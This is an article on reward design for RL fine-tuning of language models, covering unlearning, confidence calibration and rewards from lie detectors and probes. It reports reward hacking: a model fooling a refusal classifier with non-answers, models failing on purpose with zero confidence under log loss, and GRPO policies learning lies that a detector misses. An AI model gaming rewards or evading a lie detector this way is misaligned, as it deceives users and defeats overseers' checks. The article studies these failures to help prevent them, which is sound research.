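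The refusal reward mostly produced refusals, as intended. But the 7-billion-parameter model sometimes exploited the classifier with answers that were not refusals. When asked how Marlon Brando's acting technique had influenced film, it answered only, "This method is transformative." The classifier labeled this a refusal, although the model had neither declined to answer nor claimed ignorance.

The rubric also had no criterion for accuracy. One answer to a question about Bruce Lee earned full marks for a general discussion of martial arts, even though it was vague and made doubtful claims about films. The same kind of omission lowered factual correctness in the medical experiments with rubrics.

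The rubric's high rate of refusal or avoidance includes any answer that avoids the topic, such as a general discussion of martial arts in response to a question about Bruce Lee. Because 98% of answers were helpful on the broader topic, most of those counted as refusal or avoidance were not bare refusals. Only 1.7% of answers directly helped with the user's question.

A user might prefer an open refusal to an unexplained change of subject. The rubric gives low scores to apologies and policy statements, so it may discourage the model from saying that it is withholding something. OpenAI's safe-completion training instead rewards a brief explanation along with the alternatives.

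The evidence has other limits. All the models are small by current standards, and the researchers ran each combination of person, model size and reward only once. The model judge used for evaluation is independent of the training reward, but it belongs to the same GPT-5 series as the judge inside the rubric and may make some of the same mistakes. The researchers also tested only each model's most likely answer, so a model that looked safe might reveal more under ordinary random sampling.

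### Why the benchmark showed forgetting every time

RWKU's forget score fell with all four rewards because it depends on overlap with the expected answer. If the expected answer is the name of a book, the model can omit it by refusing, giving a false answer, making a vague remark or usefully discussing the genre. The score does not distinguish between these responses.

The forget score's ranking of the rewards was also misleading for the 3-billion-parameter model. By that measure, the word-list reward did best, with a fall of 0.316, although nearly a third of the resulting model's answers in the evaluation revealed facts about the person. The rubric reward produced a fall of only 0.218, with almost no leakage.

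The benchmark can also miss a large change. After training with the refusal reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model refused or avoided every unseen question about a typical person, yet its median forget score fell by only 0.024. This may be because refusals learned on questions don't carry over well to other formats. RULE's SFT stage, which trains a model to refuse questions, reduced the score from 70.3 to 43.0 on ordinary questions but only from 85.6 to 77.1 on fill-in-the-blank items.

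The training reward can't replace reading the answers either. In the Marx example, the reward was high because the classifier made a mistake. Balbastre and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating leakage, refusals and usefulness on unseen questions alongside the benchmark.

### When the policy never produces the wanted answer

A reward that describes the goal well is of little use if the model never gives an answer that earns it. To test how much this matters, Balbastre and colleagues repeated the training without the SFT stage. They stopped a run after its first pass through the data if at most 5% of its eight-answer groups contained answers with different scores. If nearly all answers score zero and the chance of scoring higher is the same for every question, a run falls below this threshold when fewer than about one answer in 150 scores above zero.

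With the word-list, anti-refusal and refusal rewards, the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models both passed this test for all ten people. With the rubric, the smaller model passed for only five people and the larger for only two. The rubric is the reward closest to the goal, but it was the hardest to start training with on these models. The other three rewards all give at least partial credit for refusing or avoiding the question, which is simpler than writing a useful answer about a neighbouring topic.

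The larger models had trouble with every reward. With the rubric, the 3-billion-parameter model passed the test for one person and the 7-billion-parameter model for none. The full results list no successful runs for the other rewards at these sizes. These models stated facts about the person so consistently that the answers in a group nearly always received the same score. In trial runs with the word-list reward, increasing the group size from 8 to 16 and then 32 did not fix this.

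A model could pass the test without learning the goal. In the one successful 3-billion-parameter run with the rubric, 98.3% of the answers still revealed facts about the person.

The SFT stage solved the starting problem. The researchers generated answers that moved from questions about each person to a neighbouring topic, then trained the model on them until more than 10% of its sampled answers earned full marks under the rubric. At 10%, about 57% of groups of eight sampled answers contain at least one with full marks. All four rewards then worked for all ten people at every model size. SFT alone had left leakage at 89% in the 3-billion-parameter model, so most of the suppression came from reinforcement learning.

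This preparation gave the rubric an advantage. The SFT examples showed the kind of answer that the rubric rewards, and the rubric determined when SFT stopped. The experiment gives good evidence that the rubric can select the desired behaviour once the policy produces it occasionally. It doesn't show how the rubric would compare with the other rewards from a neutral starting point.

Simpler rewards can have the same difficulty. Llama-3-8B rarely refuses questions about famous people, and without RULE's SFT stage its forget score fell only from 76.9 to 71.4. When Zhang and colleagues replaced SFT with a system prompt telling the model to forget the person, the score fell to 44.2, compared with 27.7 for the full method.

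### Grading failures, scoring tokens and replaying hard questions

Developers can also get more information from unsuccessful answers. Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, replaced PURGE's pass/fail score with

$$e^{-m/\tau}$$

where $m$ is the number of times listed terms occur in the answer. With $\tau = 0.5$, the setting that worked best, an answer with one occurrence scores 0.135 and one with two scores 0.018. GRPO can now favour the first answer even if all eight contain listed terms, and its normalization can turn this small difference in scores into a strong update.

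Another version gives more weight to terms closely connected with the person, so naming Stephen King lowers the reward more than naming a minor associate. On Phi-3-Mini, training with the best form of this weighted reward produced as much forgetting in 500 steps as the pass/fail reward did in 1,500. The version that only counted terms ended with slightly worse forget scores than the pass/fail reward. Both graded rewards still depend on particular words, so they speed up training but still miss paraphrases.

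Balbastre and colleagues' rubric has intermediate scores, but it gives zero to every answer that reveals anything, whether one detail or the person's whole career. Partial credit for revealing less might allow training to start without SFT, although they did not test this.

Xu and colleagues instead change which parts of an answer receive the reward. In the sentence "Stephen King's first published novel is Carrie", only the title contains the fact to forget, but RULE's reward applies equally to every token. Their method, KARU, starts from the ideal of matching a retrained model. Let $\pi(v)$ be the current model's probability for a token $v$ at some position in the answer, and $\pi_{\text{ret}}(v)$ the retrained model's. Reducing the KL divergence between the two models is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a token reward of

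$$-\log\frac{\pi(v)}{\pi_{\text{ret}}(v)}$$

If the current model gives "Carrie" a probability of 90% and the retrained model gives it 1%, the reward is about −4.5. The reward rises to zero as the two probabilities become equal, so training would stop at the correct likelihood. Gradient ascent and NPO cannot identify that likelihood.

Developers don't have the retrained model, so KARU keeps only the sign of the reward. On questions about the forgotten person, it gives −1 to tokens that carry the knowledge and +1 to refusal tokens. On other questions, it reverses the signs. This simplification removes the stopping point and assumes that the ideal model would refuse, whereas a retrained model might guess.

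On Llama-3-8B with GRPO, token rewards lowered RULE's forget score from 32.5 to 25.6. KARU also flattens the model's predictions where the forgotten fact would appear, because models tend to be uncertain about facts they never learned. This lowered the forget score to 22.1, but also lowered the retain score from 70.4 to 65.3. Sampling more of the retain questions that most resembled the forget set raised the retain score to 71.1, with a forget score of 22.6. All of these are RWKU scores. The lower forget scores show that the expected words became rarer, but they don't measure how useful the new answers were.

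*Replay What Matters* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses questions that remain difficult late in RULE's training, when the model handles the easy questions well and its answers to them produce almost no update. Its method, ReRULE, stores groups of answers with a low average reward early in training and reuses them later. It adjusts the weight of each stored answer according to how much more or less likely the current policy is to write it than the policy that originally did.

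The benefit of replay depended on the task. When a Llama 2 model had to forget the Harry Potter books, replay raised the retain score from 46.3 to 56.2 without weakening forgetting. Storing random groups instead of difficult ones gave no improvement. On a small version of TOFU, replay did not improve forgetting and slightly lowered general ability. On RWKU, it reduced the forget score from 27.7 to 24.2 (lower is better), but the rated helpfulness of answers about the forgotten people fell from 71.9 to 56.3. Training took 5% to 11% longer with replay.

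Replay makes better use of rare successes but can't create them, so the model still learns nothing from a stored group in which every answer scored zero.

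## Honesty: rewarding calibrated confidence

Part of honesty is telling users how likely an answer is to be wrong. When developers know the right answers, they can check this directly. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. But the usual training reward for such questions scores only whether the answer is right, which pushes models towards confident guessing.

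### Why a reward for correctness encourages guessing

If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that under such grading, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes. Most popular benchmarks they reviewed grade this way. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

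A correctness reward also ignores the model's confidence, so training does nothing to correct poor calibration. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), Ma, Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO and a correctness reward. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and it became more overconfident on competition problems even though it solved more of them.

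### Making the truth pay

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a stated confidence $q$ once the outcome $a$ is known, where $a = 1$ for a right answer and $a = 0$ for a wrong one. The rule is proper if stating the true probability minimizes the average penalty. The absolute error $|q-a|$ is not proper. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is $0.7(1-q) + 0.3q = 0.7 - 0.4q$, which is lowest when the model claims to be certain ($q = 1$).

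The Brier score, $(q-a)^2$, is proper. If $p$ is the true probability of being right, it averages $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, which is lowest at $q = p$. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) subtract it from the correctness reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards: Training LMs to Reason About Their Uncertainty*. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses

$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

The average reward is

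$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The best confidence for any given answer is therefore $q = p$, which earns $p^2$. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, RLCR gives the model an average reward of 0.49 for stating 70% confidence and 0.40 for claiming certainty. If the chance is 30%, the average reward is 0.09 for stating 30% and −0.40 for claiming certainty. RLCR therefore directly optimizes both accuracy and calibration, and the two terms do not compete at the optimum.

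### RLCR against classifiers and probes

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, what might be wrong with that answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, so the model often lacked facts it needed to be sure of its answer.

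The paper compared RLCR with a model trained on correctness alone, and obtained that model's confidence in four ways: asking it directly, averaging the probabilities of the tokens in its answer, fitting a linear probe to its activations, and training a second 7-billion-parameter model to classify its answers as right or wrong. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten confidence bins, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The last two columns are averages over six other datasets, which cover trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

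| Source of the confidence | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | HotpotQA calibration error | Other accuracy (%) | Other calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Correctness-only model, asked directly | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| The same, token probability | 63.0 | 0.36 | 53.9 | 0.42 |
| The same, linear probe | 63.0 | 0.10 | 53.9 | 0.38 |
| The same, best classifier | 63.0 | 0.07 | 53.9 | 0.24 |
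| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly matched the correctness-only model's accuracy on HotpotQA and had the lowest calibration error, without needing a second model. On the other datasets, correctness-only training made calibration worse, while RLCR roughly halved the original error to 0.21. That error is still large, and the model remained overconfident on those datasets. When it gave several incompatible answers to the same question, its confidences in them often added up to more than 100%.

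Low calibration error doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. A model that is right 63% of the time and always states 63% has no calibration error, but users can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random from the other datasets, RLCR gives the right one higher confidence about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for the best alternative. On HotpotQA, token probabilities separated right from wrong answers slightly better than RLCR did (72% against 69%), although those probabilities were badly calibrated.

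Most of the calibration gain came from the reward. Prompting the model trained only for correctness to discuss its uncertainty lowered its HotpotQA calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model reached 0.09 even without that discussion. The gain varied between models. The error fell from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

When Damani and colleagues trained models on mathematics, RLCR again kept accuracy almost unchanged (72.7% against 72.9%) and lowered calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. Because the model's discussions of its uncertainty were generic, they tried a variant that began with SFT on 500 examples in which a stronger model had written the discussions. This variant had the best calibration, with an error of 0.08 on mathematics and 0.18 on other subjects. But its accuracy on other subjects was only 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for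 plain RLCR and 52.5% for correctness-only training.

The cause was mostly superficial. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field, apparently a pattern carried over from mathematics. Adding a warning against this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%, with a calibration error of 0.21.

### How log loss rewards deliberate mistakes

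The log loss is also proper. Its penalty is $-\log q$ for a right answer and $-\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one. If it replaces the Brier score in the reward, a calibrated answer earns on average

$$p - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the outcome is. At $p = 0.5$ this is 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19. A model can instead give an answer it knows to be wrong and state zero confidence. It gets no credit for correctness, but it has predicted its own failure perfectly, so it earns 0.

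| Chance of being right | Calibrated answer, Brier score | Calibrated answer, log loss | Deliberately wrong answer, either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 | 0 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0 |

Under log loss with a bonus of 1 for a right answer, a model with less than about a 65% chance of being right does better by failing on purpose. Damani and colleagues trace this to the penalty for right answers given with low confidence. To remove the incentive to fail, the bonus must be at least as large as the extra penalty for being right rather than wrong, at every confidence $q$. Under the Brier score, that extra penalty is $1-2q$, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. Under log loss, it is $\log((1-q)/q)$, which grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero, so no fixed bonus is large enough. As with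 the unbounded losses used for unlearning, this one term can outweigh the rest of the objective.

A bounded rule can also fail if its weight is too large. With twice the Brier penalty, a calibrated answer earns $2p^2 - p$, which is negative when $p$ is below 50%. RLCR gives the Brier score the largest safe weight.

To test the exploit, Damani and colleagues built a task in which the model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the Brier score, the model was right 34.4% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02. With log loss, it gave the invalid answer almost every time, so its accuracy was zero and its calibration was perfect. On HotpotQA, however, the model with log loss showed no sign of the exploit and was right 59.5% of the time.

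In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) did find the exploit on ordinary datasets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different rewards on HotpotQA, on a version of HotpotQA with two random paragraphs removed from each question, and on DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy in percent.

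| Reward | HotpotQA | Paragraphs removed, easy | Paragraphs removed, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 65.7 | 62.7 | 21.0 | 53.1 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 65.0 | 63.2 | 20.3 | 51.1 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 65.1 | 53.0 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| Correctness minus log loss | 64.7 | 20.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness minus 0.19 × log loss | 65.4 | 62.7 | 20.9 | 53.3 |

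The pattern fits the break-even points fairly well. On full HotpotQA questions, where the model was right about 65% of the time, none of the rewards did much damage. With paragraphs removed, the relative losses were largest on the hardest questions. On DeepMath, the model stopped answering correctly altogether under both faulty rewards, and some of its responses were just "Unknown" with zero confidence. When the weight of the log loss is reduced to 0.19, the exploit increases expected reward only if the chance of success is about 1% or less, and accuracy stayed normal with that weight.

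The exploit is possible because the policy controls whether its answer is right. The best classifier in the HotpotQA comparison was also trained with log loss, but it judged answers that another model had already written, so it couldn't make them wrong. *Narrow Decision Models*, by Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), covers a similar case, in which a model only assigns probabilities to a fixed list of options. If the labels are known, developers can then minimize a proper scoring rule by gradient descent, which has the same optimum as reinforcement learning but avoids the noise from sampling.

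Tan and colleagues also show that a reward can penalize confident errors without limit and still be safe. For example, it can give $q$ for a right answer and $q + \log(1-q)$ for a wrong one. Stating the true probability is still optimal, and a right answer never scores lower than a wrong one at the same confidence. But training may not find this safe optimum. The reward worked about as well as the others on most datasets, yet accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems fell to 33.1%.

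### Does calibration cost accuracy?

RLCR's proof concerns the best possible policy, but training toward that policy may still go poorly. Ma and colleagues prove that if a model is overconfident and its confidence tends to be higher on correct responses, the gradients for accuracy and calibration conflict. Lowering confidence then also makes correct responses less likely. In their experiments on competition mathematics, RLCR improved Qwen3-8B's calibration, but the model solved fewer problems than it did with correctness-only training.

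They therefore apply the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and a calibration reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. The calibration reward also uses the share of sampled answers that were right, which is less noisy than a single outcome. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the method matched the accuracy of correctness-only training and beat RLCR by 4.3%. Calibration error fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128.

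Damani and colleagues had tried a simpler separation on HotpotQA. They took a model already trained only for correctness and added calibration training, leaving its answers out of the loss. Accuracy held at 62.0%, but calibration error was 0.08, worse than RLCR's 0.03. Separation may therefore work better when the model learns accuracy and calibration together.

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) instead adds a second confidence to RLCR. The model outputs one confidence in its answer, $c_a$, and another in its reasoning, $c_r$. The reward subtracts a further penalty of $\lambda_{\text{pos}}(c_a - c_r)^2$ if the answer is right and $\lambda_{\text{neg}}\,c_r^2$ if it is wrong, with adjustable weights $\lambda_{\text{pos}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{neg}}$. The first penalty discourages high confidence in an answer when confidence in its reasoning is low, and the second discourages confidence in reasoning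 that led to a wrong answer.

Lee and Lee trained two models on mathematics and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks and six from other subjects. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, then calibration error.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, other subjects | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Qwen3-8B, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 56.9 / 0.40 | 47.6 / 0.50 | 66.6 / 0.32 | 47.2 / 0.48 |
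| RLCR | 54.8 / 0.22 | 46.0 / 0.20 | 66.0 / 0.16 | 51.0 / 0.22 |
| RL-ARC | 56.5 / 0.18 | 47.3 / 0.16 | 66.1 / 0.15 | 51.6 / 0.17 |

RL-ARC recovered most of the accuracy that RLCR had lost on Qwen2.5-7B, and calibration improved in every column. However, its reward is no longer proper. If both weights equal $\lambda$, the best answer confidence works out at

$$c_a = \frac{p}{1+\lambda p(1-p)}$$

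which is always a little below the true probability when the outcome is uncertain. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a model that is right half the time should state 44%. Models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar subjects, so some of RL-ARC's advantage there may come from a general push towards lower confidence. The ablation on Qwen2.5-7B is consistent with this. On other subjects, the penalty for wrong answers alone gave a calibration error of 0.15, while the penalty for right answers alone gave 0.21, no better than RLCR.

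### Paying a model to abstain

Many users would rather see "I don't know" than an answer with 20% confidence. Developers can reward this by giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. Answering then earns $p - (1-p)L$ on average, so it pays only when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 puts it at 90%. Kalai and colleagues recommend grading benchmarks this way and stating the penalty in the prompt. They tested four leading models from 2025 on SimpleQA with the equivalent rule stated as partial credit for abstaining. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four gave so many wrong answers that they would have scored higher by never answering.

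As a training reward, this teaches the model less than RLCR does, because the model learns only which side of the threshold a question falls on. Damani and colleagues trained a model with half credit for abstaining, then asked it to answer every question and state its confidence. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31.

A worse problem is that the model may learn never to answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, by Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), explains how. If the model answers with probability $\sigma(v)$, the gradient of the reward with respect to $v$ contains the factor $\sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$, which approaches zero as the model stops answering. The usual KL penalty is meant to pull the model back towards its starting behaviour, but its gradient contains the same factor. If answering every question would lose points on average, the many hard questions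 push the model towards abstaining. Because the model uses the same weights for all questions, it also stops answering the easy ones. Both gradients are then close to zero, so training does little to reverse this.

Che and colleagues demonstrated the collapse by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. On 500 easy questions, the model's median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When forced to respond, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not forgotten the answers. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps and recovered only after more than 6,000. During a collapse the average reward rises towards zero, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

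GRPO adds another distortion. If one response in a group of eight is a wrong answer and the other seven abstain, the wrong answer's normalized advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty was 1 or 9, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty's size. Once answers become this rare, the threshold is effectively 50%, regardless of the threshold the developers intended.

*KARL*, by Gao and colleagues (2026), also reports that a fixed abstention reward made the policy abstain too much early in training, and that the policy did not recover. Other researchers adjust the reward for each question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) first estimates how often a search agent can answer each question, gives a larger reward for abstaining on the ones it usually gets wrong, and corrects the reward if the agent starts to abstain too often or too rarely. *TIAR* (2026) gives abstaining a reward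 of up to 1 when all attempts at a question fail and a penalty of up to 1 when they all succeed. The break-even point remains 50%, but the wrong choice loses more reward on clear cases.

Fixed rewards sometimes work. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the abstention reward gave direct control over the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. Che and colleagues suggest that earlier successes used a penalty of 1 and training data on which answering probably earned a positive reward on average. They designed their own training mixtures to violate the second condition.

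Their remedy is to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence, and developers withhold low-confidence answers only after deployment. The reward is the same as RLCR's, except that the bonus for a right answer is 2 instead of 1. At zero confidence, RLCR rewards right and wrong answers equally, so a model stuck there has no incentive to improve. The larger bonus provides one. With this reward, the share of questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter model would answer after deployment rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A small trained layer computed the confidence from the model's internal state, so the experiment did not test confidence stated in words.

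### Questions without an answer key

All these rewards require checking the model's answers against known ones, and even small errors in that check matter. Damani and colleagues kept only mathematics problems with numerical answers because mistakes by the automatic checker could destabilize training. If a judge model did the grading, a proper scoring rule would teach the policy to predict whether the judge will accept an answer. For medical advice or a long report, the judge's acceptance may be a poor guide to whether the answer is true.

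Calibration is also only one part of honesty. The model that exploited log loss was perfectly calibrated but deliberately gave useless answers. A calibrated model can also mislead users by leaving out something important, or lie about what it did during a task. Developers usually have no answer key to check for such lies, so some use a lie detector or a probe to score honesty instead.

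## Honesty: rewarding what a lie detector or a probe reports

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as deceptiveness, from a model's internal activations. If a model's activations differ when it says something it knows to be false, a probe can detect lies where developers don't have the correct answers to check against. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, cite earlier probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers in test scenarios while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

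Developers could let such a detector influence the reward. A model trained this way might become honest, or it might learn to tell only the lies that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave observed both outcomes, and some of their models lied in more than 85% of responses. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reward a model for correcting its own false claims, and 58% fewer false claims remained with their full system.

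### An objective that pays for undetected lies

Cundy and Gleave simulate a company with two kinds of labeller. Cheap labellers can't spot lies and tend to prefer them to the truth. Expensive labellers can spot lies, but the company can't afford to have them check every response, so a lie detector screens the responses and sends them the suspicious ones.

The experiment uses DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 prompts, each paired with a truthful and a deceptive response. Each prompt gives an AI assistant several facts, including at least one it has a reason to hide. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. One response admits the incident and the other denies it. A response counts as deceptive only if the facts in the prompt directly contradict it, so the researchers can measure how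 often a trained model really lies.

They trained the detector on 5% of the dataset, using activations from a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They labelled most of the remaining pairs according to these payoffs:

| Response | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Lie that the detector misses | +2 |
| Truth | +1 |
| Lie that the detector catches | −1 |

The Bradley–Terry formula converts the payoffs into how often the simulated labellers prefer each response. The labellers choose an undetected lie over the truth 73% of the time. The formula gives 12% for a detected lie, although the paper states 5%.

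This objective still gives a policy that always tells lies the detector misses twice the reward of an honest one, and Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that such a policy is the best one under these rewards. They study the method because they expect developers to adopt something similar to save on expensive labels, and they don't present it as a safe way to train. The objective is a surrogate for honesty, since it rewards what a labeller would approve of and penalizes only the lies that get caught.

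If the detector catches a share $d$ of lies at random, a lie earns on average

$$2(1-d) - d = 2 - 3d$$

which is less than the 1 point for the truth whenever $d$ is above one third. A detector that caught half of all lies would then be enough to make honesty pay. In practice, most responses from models trained with GRPO were deceptive when the detection rate was below about 70%.

Some lies are easier to detect than others. Suppose the detector catches 80% of one kind of lie and 10% of another, and six in seven lies in the dataset are of the first kind. The overall detection rate is 70%, and the average lie earns −0.1. But lies of the second kind earn 1.7 on average, well above the reward for telling the truth. Reinforcement learning therefore favours the lies the detector misses. The detection rate measured on the dataset then no longer applies to the lies that the trained policy tells.

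### What determined whether the models lied

Cundy and Gleave trained policies with GRPO and DPO on the same prompts and labels. They varied the detection rate by moving the detector's threshold, and had GPT-4o judge whether the finished models' responses were deceptive. GPT-4o agreed with human labels 91% of the time. Three of the policies, each tested on 100 prompts, show the pattern:

| Algorithm | Lies caught during labelling | Deceptive responses after training |
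|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception jumped to over 85% once the detection rate fell below roughly 70% to 75%, although an appendix gives a threshold nearer 60% for the same setup. With DPO, deception rose gradually and stayed under 25% at realistic detection rates. The original Llama model already lied on 22% of these prompts, often because the prompt said that someone was forcing the assistant to lie. So a rate just under 25% shows that DPO avoided the jump in deception seen with GRPO, but it doesn't show that DPO made the model more honest.

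Exploration probably explains the difference. GRPO scores the policy's own responses, here with a reward model fitted to the labels, so the policy gets direct feedback on which of its lies earn a high score. DPO can learn from its fixed pairs that labellers often prefer lies, but it has little chance to learn which lies go undetected. A policy that lied exactly as often as the labels favour lying would lie 73% of the time with no detector and 5% to 12% of the time with a perfect one. DPO's results were fairly close to a straight line between those points.

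The strength of the KL penalty also mattered for GRPO. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, raising the KL coefficient $\beta$ reduced deception towards zero. When $\beta$ was below 0.05, about 90% of responses were undetected lies. With a detector that caught about 91%, $\beta$ made much less difference. For DPO, $\beta$ made no significant difference.

The best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, which shows why the effect can be so large. Suppose the reference model tells an undetected lie once in 1,000 responses and otherwise tells the truth. The lie earns one point more, so the penalty multiplies its odds by $e^{1/\beta}$:

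| $\beta$ | Undetected lies under the best policy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 96% |

In the experiments with gold reward models, a KL penalty did no better than stopping training early. Here it can keep a policy honest by holding it close to the reference model, but only because that model is mostly honest. If the reference model were deceptive, the penalty would preserve the deception.

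### Why a more accurate reward model made things worse

Undetected lies earn 2 points however rare they are, so the payoffs alone don't explain why GRPO produced honest models when the detector was good. Cundy and Gleave attribute this to the reward model having too few examples of undetected lies to learn from. Among the 58,500 pairs used for preference learning, a detector that catches 70% of lies leaves about 17,500 undetected, while one that catches 95% leaves about 2,900. With so few examples, the reward model can't reliably distinguish undetected lies from detected ones, so it gives lies in general low scores.

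To test this, they gave another reward model the exact payoff of each response instead of only the labellers' choices. This model learned the objective better. Greater accuracy usually helps, but this objective rewards deception, so the policies trained with the model lied more. Those policies became honest only when the detection rate was above about 75%, versus about 60% for policies trained with the ordinary reward model in the same comparison.

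The explanation is probably incomplete. As the detection rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of undetected lies that this second reward model recognized rose only from about 35% to 55%, while deception rose much more, from about 25% to 90%.

It also means that the honest outcome might not last as models improve, because a more capable reward model could learn to recognize undetected lies from fewer examples. But detectors also seem to improve with scale. Given one truthful and one deceptive response, the detector scored the deceptive one higher 98.1% of the time with a 1-billion-parameter model and 99.5% with a 70-billion-parameter one. Policies with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend in deception, and Cundy and Gleave did not train larger ones.

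Developers can catch more lies by lowering the detector's threshold, but they will also flag more honest responses. The detector caught about 68% of lies when it wrongly flagged 0.1% of honest responses, about 91% when it flagged 1%, and more than 99% only when it flagged over 10%. In the main experiment, a false alarm only wastes an expensive label. Cundy and Gleave also tried a cheaper version in which the detector's result is final, so a wrongly flagged honest response gets a reward of −1. In a typical case this would save about 48,600 expensive labels. Early results were similar to those of the main experiment at detection rates up to 90%, but deception increased again at higher rates, where false alarms became common.

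The detector could sometimes still pick up a deceptive policy. In the run with 93% lies, nearly all responses scored below the threshold used in labelling, but many scored well above typical honest responses. A lower threshold could have caught many of them, with more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave advise developers to keep a separate monitor out of training to check for deceptive policies. They also recommend a detection rate above 90%, an algorithm such as DPO that explores less, and a strong penalty for moving away from a trusted, honest model.

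### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Prasad and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, worked on hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. They used Gemma-3-12B-IT and about 20,000 questions needing long answers, on subjects such as medicine, law and history. A typical answer contains about 64 checkable claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro can check them with web search, but doing so throughout reinforcement learning would be very expensive. So they used Gemini to label a large dataset once, then trained probes to predict those labels.

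Each round of reinforcement learning works as follows:

1. The model writes an answer. One probe finds the individual claims, and another estimates how likely each one is to be false.
2. If that estimate is at least 70%, the researchers show the model its claim in a new context and ask it to maintain, retract or correct it.
3. The model writes 32 responses. A probe for corrections or a probe for retractions estimates how likely each response is to have resolved the error.

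The reward is mostly the probe's estimate, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. A retraction earns 65% as much as a correction with the same estimate, because admitting uncertainty is easier than supplying the right fact. Retractions earn even less when they make up more than 40% of responses. The original Gemma model also judges whether each response is readable and specific. An unreadable response earns −0.2 and a vague one earns 0, whatever the probe reports.

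This objective is closer to a direct target than Cundy and Gleave's. The probe scores whether a response resolves the error, which is what the developers want, although the probe can make mistakes. The reward applies only to responses about flagged claims, not to the original answer.

The probes provided a better signal than the model's own written judgments. The researchers had the untrained model write 256 responses to each flagged claim, then selected one. Selecting by probe score resolved 34% of the real errors, compared with 22% when the same model graded the responses in writing. In an earlier version of the project, they used those written grades as the reward for reinforcement learning, and the policy hallucinated more than before. They did not repeat that run with the final method.

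### Where the 58% comes from

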